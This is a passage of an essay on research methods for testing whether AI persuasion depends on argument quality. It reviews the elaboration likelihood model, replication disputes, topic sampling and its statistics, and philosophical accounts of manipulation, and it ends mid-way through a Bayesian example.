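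The strong arguments also described more desirable outcomes than the weak ones. One weak argument said that the exam would make students more anxious, which most students would count against it. When Charles Areni and Richard Lutz asked participants to assess Petty and Cacioppo's arguments in 1988, the participants judged the strong arguments' outcomes to be more desirable but not more probable. Quality effects with these materials may therefore show that students prefer higher salaries to more anxiety, rather than that they can tell good evidence from bad.

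To separate the two, the 2002 study's experiment at the University of Nijmegen kept the benefits of an exam the same and weakened only the support for them. In the weak version, the university whose grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The claim that the exam had improved teaching came from a teacher instead of the education ministry, and the evidence on salaries came from one hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

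The researchers found no effect of argument quality on attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam. But with only 60 students, the study had 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so this null result is inconclusive. The thoughts the students listed are more informative, because only two of the 302 mentioned the planted flaws. Even if half of the thoughts came from students who read the strong version, two out of about 150 is very few.

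The manipulation failed by Petty and Cacioppo's definition, because the weak version didn't evoke more unfavourable thoughts. But the weak version did have worse evidence by the independent standard, so the result suggests that the students didn't notice the difference.

A null result applies only to the kinds of flaw that the researchers put in the weak arguments. O'Keefe expects people to be sensitive to some flaws and not others, and points to evidence that they give a single example too much weight compared with statistics, even when they think carefully. Someone reading arguments about exams might accept a salary claim based on one catering school but reject an argument that has nothing to do with exams. Researchers who find no quality effect in an AI study should therefore describe exactly what was wrong with the weak arguments.

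### Can a language model judge the arguments?

Large AI persuasion studies can produce more arguments than human experts could assess, so researchers may want a language model to judge them. Whether its ratings are independent depends partly on what it is asked. If asked how persuasive an argument is, a model trained on human writing may simply predict how people would react. Its ratings would then be circular in the same way as a pretest.

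Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness*, tested whether making English and German arguments more or less emotional changes how convincing people and 11 language models judge them to be. The models broadly followed the human pattern but often failed to capture the effect of emotion on individual judgments. Agreement with people isn't always an advantage for a researcher who wants an independent standard, because a model that fails to detect the same flaws as ordinary readers can't show that those readers missed them.

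Another risk is using the same model to write and judge the arguments. A model that misclassifies an irrelevant statistic as relevant could put it in the strong version and then rate that version highly. Chen and Eger used GPT-4o both to rewrite arguments and to classify whether they were emotional, with up to five rounds of rewriting if the classification was wrong. But they also had three people compare each of 50 rewritten arguments with its original, and the average score for similarity of content was 4.5 out of 5. In the main study, participants judged which arguments evoked stronger emotions.

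An argument-quality experiment needs to do the reverse, changing the reasons while keeping the emotion, style and length the same. A model can help judge the arguments by answering specific questions, such as whether the evidence concerns the policy or whether something else could explain that evidence. To test the model as a judge, researchers can plant flaws in some arguments, then compare how many the model and trained human judges find and how often each reports a flaw that isn't there.

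## Were the readers thinking about the arguments?

Almost none of the students in the Nijmegen experiment mentioned the flaws planted in the arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, readers should miss such flaws most often when they have little reason to think about the message. A null effect of argument quality in an AI study may therefore be due to how carefully participants read the arguments rather than to how the AI persuades.

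### The 1981 experiment

According to Petty and colleagues, argument quality should matter more to people with a stake in an issue. These people are more motivated to check the arguments, because a wrong opinion could harm them, and often better able to, because they have usually thought about the issue before.

Their experiment on graduation exams mainly tested motivation. They told half the students that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that any change would come in ten years, long after they had left. They also told half the students that the tape came from a high-school class, and the other half that it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. With strong and weak versions of the tape, this made eight groups of about 18 students. The table shows each group's average attitude, in units of roughly one standard deviation.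 Students who heard no tape averaged −0.18.

| Exam and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, expert commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years, expert commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years, high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

The quality effect averaged 1.1 among students who might have to take the exam and 0.3 among the others. But attributing the tape to experts raised agreement by only 0.1 in the first group, compared with 0.7 in the second. In the razor experiment, Petty and colleagues also found a larger quality effect among students with a reason to care about the product.

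These estimates are imprecise. The two quality effects differ by about 0.8, and the published test implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.4 for that difference. For students who would never take the exam, the interval for the quality effect runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so they may have responded to quality even though the difference between the strong and weak tapes was not significant.

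The third row of the table resembles the result that makes people suspect an AI of bypassing reason. Compared with no message, the strong tape moved these students 0.58 towards the exam and the weak tape moved them 0.43, although neither change was significant in such small groups. Other students heard the same tapes from the same supposed experts, and differed only in expecting the exam next year. The strong tape moved them 0.82 towards the exam, and the weak one moved them 0.20 away from it.

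The students with no stake were still listening, since they recalled about as many arguments as the others did. Students who recalled more arguments did not agree more in either version. In AI studies that screen participants with attention checks or questions about what the text said, a participant can likewise read every word and pass without considering whether the evidence is any good.

### Do people who enjoy thinking respond more to quality?

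Some people think hard about a message even when it doesn't affect them, because they enjoy thinking. Psychologists call this trait "need for cognition" and measure it by asking people how much they like complex and abstract thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) tested whether this trait increases the effect of argument quality, again with arguments for a graduation exam. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Need for Cognition*, students who scored high on the trait favoured the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, while low scorers were less sensitive to the difference.

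The finding became a standard part of the theory, and in 2014 a large team set out to repeat it. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) ran ten well-known psychology experiments at 20 universities in the United States and Canada, mainly to see whether results change over a semester. They had data from 2,365 students for the exam experiment. A second large replication followed in 2017, after a dispute about the procedure.

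The table shows the results as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in attitudes that an effect explains after setting aside the variation explained by the other effects. The last column matters most for the theory because it shows whether the effect of argument quality depended on need for cognition.

| Experiment | Students | Quality effect | Interaction of quality with need for cognition (95% interval) |
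|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, 1983 | – | 0.59 | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.29) |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | 0.033 | 0.00005 (0 to 0.002) |
| Replication with a revised procedure, 2017 | 1,219, including those who had the Many Labs 3 procedure | – | 0.024 (0.006 to 0.053) |

In Many Labs 3, strong arguments clearly persuaded more than weak ones, by about 0.37 standard deviations. But people who enjoy thinking showed no sign of responding more to the difference. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

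The effect of argument quality was significant at 9 of the 20 universities. That is about what one would expect if the effect were the same size everywhere, because a study with 118 students, the average per university, has roughly a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. A researcher at just one of these universities could easily have reported that argument quality made no difference.

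Measurement error in need for cognition can't explain why the interaction was almost exactly zero. Because time was short, the team measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the 18 or 34 in the full scales. The six questions had a reliability of 0.67, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Error of this size would reduce the variation explained by the interaction by about a third, from 0.17 to roughly 0.12.

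The smaller quality effect doesn't explain it either. Suppose students one standard deviation below average in need for cognition had ignored quality, and those one standard deviation above had responded twice as strongly as the average student. The quality effect would then have grown by 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the trait. The upper end of the Many Labs 3 interval corresponds to growth of only about 0.09.

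Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 by listing possible limitations of the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one, and found the interaction only with the revised procedure. Other researchers could check this result, which made it a better answer than asserting that the replication had been done badly.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, did so at nine locations. With the revised procedure they found the interaction (p < 0.001), though it was much smaller than in the earlier work. If the strong and weak groups were the same size, their estimate means the quality effect grew by about 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.15 to 0.47) for each standard deviation of need for cognition. However, they did not find reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better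 than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135). Luttrell, Petty and Xu's estimates of the interaction and of their procedure's advantage both fell outside the new intervals.

Defenders of the theory can fairly point out that independent teams have now found the interaction, but critics are also right that the 1983 estimate was much too large and that nobody has established why Many Labs 3 didn't find it. The 2017 replication doesn't show that the two procedures work equally well, since comparing two interactions takes even more participants than detecting one. Ebersole and colleagues recommend using the revised procedure with large samples.

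The dispute makes participants' low need for cognition a weaker explanation for a null result in an AI study than it once was. If an online sample scored half a standard deviation lower on need for cognition than students do, the 2017 estimate implies a quality effect about 0.16 standard deviations smaller, or 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. The Many Labs 3 result implies a reduction of less than 1 point. Researchers also can't assign need for cognition at random, as they could with involvement in the 1981 experiment. People who enjoy thinking may respond more to argument quality for some other reason, such as being better educated.

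### Caring about an outcome and caring about a value

Researchers who try to solve the problem of uninterested readers by choosing a topic people feel strongly about, such as abortion or immigration, may make things worse. Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly argued in 1989 that "involvement" covers states of mind that affect persuasion differently. People have outcome-relevant involvement when an issue affects whether they get what they want, as with an exam they may have to pass. They have value-relevant involvement when an issue touches on values that are important to who they are.

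In their meta-analysis, people with more outcome-relevant involvement were more persuaded by strong arguments and, less consistently, less persuaded by weak ones, as Petty and Cacioppo predict. People with more value-relevant involvement were simply harder to persuade. Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that both kinds of involvement make people think more about a message. They suggested that people whose values are at stake resist persuasion because they tend to know more about the issue and hold more extreme opinions.

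The two sides disagree about why committed people resist persuasion, but under both explanations, people can think carefully about a message without being persuaded much. Wood and colleagues found something similar when they gave people a message that contradicted their views. People who could easily recall relevant information seemed to examine the message critically and were little affected by it, while those who could recall less were more likely to change their minds.

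Topic knowledge may even determine whether outcome-relevant involvement works as predicted. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable" and proposes that a personal stake leads to relatively unbiased thinking only when people know little about the topic. Its two experiments gave this idea some support.

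An AI study about immigration could therefore find no quality effect among people who thought hard about every message. Opponents of a policy might find objections to the strong version as easily as to the weak one, while supporters might accept both. Researchers could check for this by reporting results separately by prior opinion and asking some participants to list their thoughts. If committed opponents list many objections to both versions and neither version moves them, inattention doesn't explain the null result. The graduation exam was a good topic for detecting a quality effect because it could affect the students' lives and few of them would have spent years arguing about it.

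### Does conversation make people think more?

Participants in online AI studies often have little at stake, like the students who were told that the exam was ten years away. They may earn a few dollars for reading about a policy that will never affect them, and nobody will ask them to defend their opinion afterwards. Giving them a stake is hard. Ebersole and colleagues did not run the exam experiment with their online sample because it involved deception and concerned an issue at the participant's own university.

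Conversation may hold people's attention better, since someone who has to reply to a chatbot has a reason to read what it wrote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used this idea to study elaboration. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Each participant received $3. GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view in one of four ways:

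- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help participants persuade themselves and had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the generic message would persuade least and the motivational interview most. But most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and conversation had no clear advantage. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and it had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

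Argyle and colleagues say these results raise the possibility that established theories of elaboration need to be revised or even replaced, but they also warn against reading too much into them. The warning deserves more weight for the quality effect, because the experiments didn't test whether elaboration makes argument quality matter more. The researchers kept the arguments' content similar across treatments and checked this by comparing one-sentence summaries of what the AI had argued. They had no weak version, so they couldn't see whether conversation widened the gap between good and poor arguments.

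Thinking more about an argument doesn't always make it more persuasive. In the 1981 experiment, a personal stake raised agreement by about 0.5 when the arguments were strong and lowered it by about 0.3 when they were weak. Averaged over both versions, it raised agreement by only 0.1. If GPT-4's arguments were good, more thought should have made them more persuasive, but if participants found them merely decent, the theory predicts little change. Argyle and colleagues suggest their results fit other work in which content quality matters more than elaboration. That may be right, but they didn't vary quality either.

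It is also unclear whether the conversations made people think more. The researchers describe measures of attitudes, confidence, voting intentions, respect for opponents and how persuasive the AI seemed, but none of how much participants thought about the arguments. Someone can complete six turns by typing "I guess so" each time. The participants who read a single message may already have been reading it carefully, since Argyle and colleagues chose their survey company partly for the attentiveness of its participants. In that case, having a conversation instead could not have added much thought.

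The conversations also differed from the generic message in more than one way. In both kinds of conversation, the AI knew the participant's background, so the single tailored message is the fairer comparison. In the motivational interview, the AI made no arguments of its own, so it is a poor test of whether people think harder about arguments they are given.

The null result counts against the more practical claim that a few minutes of conversation make an AI much more persuasive than one good message. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. That is more than a third of a 4-point effect, so they could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. Costello and colleagues found a probable advantage for full conversations about conspiracy theories, but those conversations also gave the AI time to answer new objections with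 more evidence.

A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would give each participant a strong or weak case, either in a single message or in a conversation, using the same cases in both formats. They would ask a separate sample to list their thoughts in each format. If conversation makes people think more about the arguments, argument quality should have a larger effect in conversation, whether or not conversation is more persuasive overall.

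### Is the null about the AI or the setting?

Suppose an AI's strong and weak messages both move inattentive participants by 8 points. Persuasion in that setting did not depend on the quality of the reasons, which is useful to know because people often read with half their attention. The result may be a good guide to how people respond when they scroll past AI-written posts about a distant election, but it is a poor guide to how someone responds when they ask a chatbot whether to have an operation, because they will have to live with the consequences.

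The result is also weak evidence about AI, since the uninvolved students in 1981 were listening to a recording of a man. To find out whether AI messages work differently, researchers can give strong and weak messages written by people to other participants from the same pool. If these show no quality effect either, the setting is the more likely cause. If they do show one, the AI's fluent style may have hidden the flaws in its weak version, or its two versions may have differed less than the human ones.

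Researchers can also look for evidence that people relied on something other than the arguments. In the 1981 study, the source's supposed expertise had a large effect on students with no stake in the exam. An AI study could present each message as coming from either a specialist medical system or a general chatbot. If the label changes people's minds and the quality of the reasons doesn't, participants were probably relying on the source. If neither makes a difference, the researchers still don't know what persuaded people.

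The most direct check is to vary the stakes. For example, researchers could truthfully tell some participants that their own state is considering the policy for next year, and give others the same messages about a distant state. Both groups read the same arguments from the same AI, so if argument quality has an effect only in the first group, the original null reflects the setting. If quality still has no effect among people who have a stake and whose listed thoughts are about the arguments, inattention is no longer a good explanation.

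## Does a result on one topic hold for others?

Suppose readers with a stake in a congestion charge think carefully about an AI's messages on it, and the strong and weak versions persuade them equally. That result is about two texts on one policy. Argument quality might make a difference if the same AI argued about vaccination or prison sentences, and recruiting more people for the congestion-charge study wouldn't show whether it does.

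When a study tests only one set of arguments, its standard error reflects chance differences between people, but not how much the result would change with other texts. Many Labs 3 has this limitation despite its 2,365 students, because it tested one set of arguments about one exam. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compares this design to a study of sex differences that examines one man and one woman. Measuring those two people more often would make the comparison between them more precise, but it would reveal nothing about other men and women.

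### Messages as a sample

Psychologists first argued about this in research on language. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, another 20 of each might give a different result, because the researcher has sampled words as well as people. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) credits Coleman (1964) with the first version of this argument and Clark (1973) with the more influential one. Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of generalizing to other words from an analysis that treats words as fixed, since such an analysis supports conclusions only about the words tested. Researchers can instead treat the words as random, meaning as a sample from a larger set, which adds the variation between words to the uncertainty of the result.

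Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs brought the argument to persuasion research in 1983. According to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999), Jackson and Jacobs wanted researchers to include several messages of each kind and treat the differences between messages as random variation. Morley proposed instead that each study use a single message and that meta-analysts combine the studies later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* defends the multiple-message design as more dependable, efficient and practical, but *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994) describes whether to treat messages as fixed or random as still controversial.

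Using a single pair of messages limits generalisation, and Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that it also makes it harder to tell what caused a difference. For example, the strong message about a congestion charge might mention children's asthma, and readers might respond to the mention of children rather than to the evidence. Accidental differences like this tend to cancel out across ten pairs, but adding topics doesn't help if the strong version differs in the same way every time, such as by always being longer.

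In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) extend the argument from messages to topics. They propose drawing a sample of topics and running the same experiment on each, so that researchers can estimate both the average effect and how much it differs between topics.

### What one topic can miss

In a hypothetical experiment, an AI's strong messages beat its weak ones by an average of 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the true effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of topics have a true quality effect between about −4.8 and 10.8 points, and about 23 percent have an effect of zero or below.

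A researcher picks one topic at random and recruits 1,600 people, half for each version. With a residual standard deviation of 20, the standard error for that topic is only 1 point. But as an estimate of the average across topics, the result has a standard error of about 4.1, because the topic itself may be unusual. The general formula is

standard error of the average effect = √(τ²/K + 4σ²/N),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between topics, K the number of topics, σ the residual standard deviation between people and N the total number of people. It assumes that the topics are a random sample and that each person reads one message. More people reduce only the second term, and more topics reduce only the first. The table applies the formula to the example.

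| Number of topics | Standard error with 1,600 people | Standard error with 16,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If an experiment uses only one topic, recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate, but spreading the original 1,600 people over 20 topics cuts the standard error by two thirds.

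If many teams each ran the one-topic study on a different random topic, about 60 percent would find that strong arguments persuade significantly more than weak ones. About 29 percent would get a null result, and 11 percent would find that weak arguments persuade significantly more. About a fifth of the teams would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Their conclusion that quality made little difference would be correct for their topic but not for the AI's persuasion in general.

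Twenty topics are not always enough. To detect the 3-point average effect with 80 percent power, a study would need about 4,600 people with 20 topics, or about 2,100 with 40. With 13 topics or fewer, no sample would be large enough, because the variation between topics alone makes the estimate too uncertain.

The example's figures are invented, but *The Limits and Strengths of Single-Topic Experiments* reports a similar calculation based on a real experiment, in which Americans learned which party supported a policy. With 1,000 people and one randomly chosen topic, the 95 percent confidence interval would contain the average effect across topics only 72 percent of the time. With 3,000 people, it would do so only 51 percent of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval around the chosen topic's effect, so the interval is more likely to miss the average across topics.

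Unlike older experiments, AI experiments can have a chatbot write a new message for every participant. Even a one-topic study then samples many texts, and the ordinary standard error includes the chance differences between them. But everyone still reads about the same topic, and the texts come from the same model and prompt. AI researchers can test many more topics, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with 707 political issues.

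### How much has the effect of argument strength varied?

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices a persuader might make, such as whether to tell a story or use humour, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. They expressed each effect as a correlation between the version of the message people received and how far it persuaded them. The median of the 30 average effects was about 0.10, equivalent to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20.

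They also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the true effect in a new, similar study is expected to lie. A confidence interval shows where the average effect across studies probably lies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the 95 percent prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that works better on average could work worse in a new study. The table shows four choices that concern reasons and evidence. A positive number means the first version named persuaded more.

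| Comparison | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.27 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | 34 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Statistical or narrative evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.31 to 0.39 |

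Argument strength has one of the larger average effects, about 7.7 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20, and the confidence interval excludes zero. But the prediction interval runs from about −3 to 19 points, so a true effect near zero in a new study would be consistent with the earlier results.

The intervals imply that the true effect varied between studies with a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, close to the 4 in the invented example. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 13 studies, which averaged about 130 participants each. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that such averages may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish small effects.

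The amount of evidence had a more consistent effect than argument strength, and was one of only two choices whose prediction interval excluded zero. This fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they told AI models to focus on facts. It is also another reason to keep the amount of evidence equal in the strong and weak versions.

Some differences between studies come from things other than topic. The 13 argument-strength effects come from a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, who was testing whether quality matters more when people think more, so the amount of thinking varied too. The audience can also change the result. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) gave the same two messages about childcare policy to three groups of Americans. One told the story of a Denver couple struggling to find affordable childcare,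 and the other made the case without characters or plot. Compared with the plain message, the story was less absorbing to a national sample and more absorbing to an online convenience sample. It also raised support among members of the public who had opposed the policies but made state legislators less willing to promote them.

Specifying the conditions more closely rarely ruled out such reversals when O'Keefe and Hoeken tried it. They analysed studies that shared a feature, such as the same type of audience or message, wherever at least ten were available. Of the 93 subsets, 90 still had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects. Argument strength is especially hard to examine this way because its 13 studies can't be divided into two groups of ten.

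### Why topics might differ

Nobody has systematically measured how the effect of argument quality varies across AI persuasion topics, so the explanations below give reasons to expect differences but can't be used to predict them.

People can spot some flaws only if they know the subject. A reader who knows that a city has no underground may notice that London is a poor guide to how a congestion charge would work there, while another reader may accept the comparison. But Wood and colleagues found that knowledge can also make people harder to persuade with any message. *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, by Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman, reports five studies with more than 11,000 people, in which the effects of text-based interventions differed greatly across settings. They propose measuring knowledge and experience, along with attentiveness and reasoning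 ability, to explain such differences. Their evidence concerns differences between readers, but readers also know more about some topics than others.

Settled opinions can affect how people judge an argument's logic. In one experiment, about 1,190 people judged whether political arguments with better or worse logic were strong. Better logic multiplied the odds of a "strong" verdict by about 1.5 in one set of 46 arguments and 2.4 in another set of 42. In both sets, people were much more likely to call an argument strong if it supported what they already believed. In the first set, better logic also made more difference when the argument supported the reader's side. If this carried over to persuasion, a study of a divisive topic could find little quality effect among opponents even though they can recognise good logic elsewhere. But the pattern was not clear in the second set, and it didn't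 reappear in the control group of a follow-up experiment. The results also concern how people judged arguments, not whether they changed their minds.

Argument quality may matter more on topics that depend mainly on facts than on those that depend mainly on values. For example, better evidence about traffic may matter a lot to someone unsure whether a congestion charge would reduce it, but very little to someone who thinks charging people to use public roads is unfair. Wu and colleagues found that AI answers changed people's views more on factual claims than on opinions, but this supports the explanation only indirectly, because it doesn't show how much the quality of the reasons mattered.

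Familiarity could also shrink the effect. Someone who has heard the best arguments about abortion for years may learn nothing from a strong message that repeats them. Political scientists call this pretreatment, because the participants have in effect received the treatment before the study begins. *The Limits and Strengths of Single-Topic Experiments* recommends choosing the topic carefully to avoid it. That advice has a drawback for AI research, since a result on an obscure farm subsidy may be a poor guide to the debates where people worry about AI persuasion.

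### The case for fewer topics and closer control

Using many topics makes it harder to check each pair of messages. A researcher with one topic can pretest every argument, match the two versions for length and tone, and have independent judges look for unintended differences. A researcher with hundreds of topics leaves much of this work to a language model, which may write a "weak" version that is not weak.

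Simonsohn thinks researchers have worried too much about whether the messages they chose resemble the ones they didn't. He would rather they chose messages so that any difference between conditions comes from the hypothesised cause, and he argues that five to ten messages can often be more than enough. With Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, he has developed Mix-and-Match, which *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes as a systematic and reproducible way to choose messages. Calculations like the one above assume that effects on different topics follow a bell curve, which he also doubts because nothing guarantees it.

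The example supports part of his case. Going from one topic to ten reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 1.6, but a hundred topics reduce it only to 1.1. Suppose that careful checking limits a study to ten topics, and that a study with 50 topics and less checking has no real difference in quality in half of its pairs. The average effect in the larger study falls from 3 points to 1.5. With a standard error of about 1.1, that effect is 1.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.9 in the smaller study. The ten well-made pairs are the better test, though even they would often miss the effect.

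Careful construction doesn't remove real variation between topics, so ten excellent pairs about transport policy would support a conclusion only about transport policy. A reasonable compromise is to define the range of topics first, sample from different parts of it and have judges check every pair. If there are too many pairs to check, the judges can check a random sample to estimate how often the manipulation failed.

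Simonsohn also recommends plotting the result for each message, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In one of his examples, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive "power pose" made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23 percent in one pose and 22 percent in the other), but it made a significant difference for about half of the individual partners. The students chose one man 47 percent of the time when his pose was constricted and 13 percent when it was expansive.

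The average effect in an argument-quality experiment could be null because strong arguments persuade more than weak ones on half of the topics and less on the other half. Perhaps readers found some of the "strong" statistics implausible. In that case, researchers would be wrong to conclude that readers ignored the reasons. With few people per topic, though, chance will also make some effects look positive and others negative, so a plot of the effects by topic should show how much spread to expect if the true effect were the same for every topic.

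### When one topic is enough

Studying a single topic is the right design when researchers want to know about that topic in particular. A health department deciding whether to use a vaccination chatbot needs to know how people respond to the chatbot's arguments about vaccines, and a result averaged over 20 policies would be less useful. The department should still test several versions of the strong and weak messages, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one pair.

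A result on one topic can also disprove a claim about all topics. If better reasons clearly make an AI more persuasive about a congestion charge, then the quality of an AI's reasons matters at least sometimes. A well-established null on the same topic would show that quality doesn't always matter. Neither result would show how many other topics follow the same pattern.

Early in research, choosing a topic where the effect should be large saves money. In the example, a topic one standard deviation above average has a quality effect of 7 points, and detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 260 people in total. Detecting a 3-point effect on a single topic would take about 1,400. The estimate from the favourable topic would overstate the average effect, but a precise null there would be stronger evidence against a general quality effect than a null on a randomly chosen topic. This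 holds only if the researchers had good grounds for expecting a large effect and recorded them before seeing the data.

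## Would a well-established null show that the AI bypassed reason?

A hypothetical study avoids all the problems described so far. In it, 16,000 attentive people read an AI's messages on 100 topics. Independent judges agree that the strong versions contain better reasons than the weak ones, and a positive control shows that the scale has room for a difference. Each version moves readers by 10 points compared with no message, and the 95 percent interval for the quality effect runs from −1 to 1.

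Better reasons made almost no difference in this study, but that doesn't show the AI bypassed anyone's reason. Someone who reasons well can end up with nearly the same view after a bad argument as after a good one. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to bypass reason.

### Manipulation as bypassing reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects as false what he takes to be the dominant philosophical account of manipulation, which he calls the "Bypass or Subvert View". On this view, manipulators always bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities, such as the capacities to revise beliefs logically, take account of new information and act on one's own judgment. Manipulators bypass these capacities when they change what someone does without engaging the capacities at all, and subvert them when they make them work badly, for example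 by frightening voters so that they give too much weight to their safety.

AI researchers often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion in similar terms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that manipulators often exploit emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass a person's scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that manipulation works without a person's full awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues consider the process of manipulation harmful even when it has no bad outcome, so how an AI persuades people matters as well as what it persuades them of.

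Influence rarely bypasses reason completely. In an example that Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her into different values. An AI's written argument can hardly work like this, because readers have to understand it before it can persuade them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if manipulation had to bypass reason completely, even nagging and guilt trips would not count.

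The best case for treating the null as a sign of manipulation uses a looser standard. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom Gorin quotes, says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Influence tracks reasons if it would have been weaker had the reasons been worse. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms doesn't track weight, even when the person on it weighs 70 kilograms. In the imagined study, the AI's influence was equally strong with good and bad reasons, so it seems not to have tracked reasons. If so, anyone who controls the AI could persuade people without having a good case.

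### Manipulators can use good reasons

This argument has a gap even on Gorin's later account, because manipulation requires the influencer to deliberately fail to track reasons. A teacher who gives her best evidence to a class that would have believed her anyway isn't manipulating her students. If researchers replaced her evidence with something worse, they might find no quality effect, but that result would reflect how readily the students believe her rather than how she chose her evidence.

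Some philosophers think that whether influence is manipulative depends entirely on the persuader. *Interpersonal Manipulation* analyses manipulation in terms of why a person chooses one means of influence over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. By that standard, a company that tells its chatbot to say whatever sells could be manipulating customers even if they respond only to good arguments. Researchers would learn more about whether the company is manipulating customers from its instructions to the chatbot than from the customers' attitudes.

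Gorin himself objects that a good reason can also work as a causal lever, and that manipulators will use one when it works better. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James manipulated Jacques by giving him arguments to reason about, and weaker arguments might well have failed.

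A defender of the Bypass or Subvert View can reply that James exploited a mistake, since Jacques was wrong to think that a life without God isn't worth living. Gorin therefore adds cases in which the target makes no mistake. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie. He spends two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was sound and she was right to believe it. Some readers may doubt that this is manipulation, since he never tells the lie. It is harder to doubt that a politician is manipulating people when he argues well for popular policies solely to gain the power to enact an unpopular one.

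Influence that doesn't work through reasons can also be innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to imagine yourself in someone else's place, and dressing well for an interview. If an AI persuaded people by describing a smoker's last months, the quality of its statistics might make no difference, but we would still have to ask whether the description was manipulative.

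### How a good reasoner can be almost indifferent to quality

A reader can have reasons to believe a claim besides those in the message, such as grounds to trust the source. Bayes' rule shows how much this trust can matter. To apply the rule, she multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

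Take a reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a congestion charge would reduce traffic, which is odds of 1 to 1. An AI tells her that it would, and she believes that the AI is right about such questions 80 percent of the time. The AI's opinion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If its argument is worthless, the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the argument is somewhat informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she should move a little further:

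worthless argument: 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, or 80 percent

better argument: 1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6, or about 86 percent.

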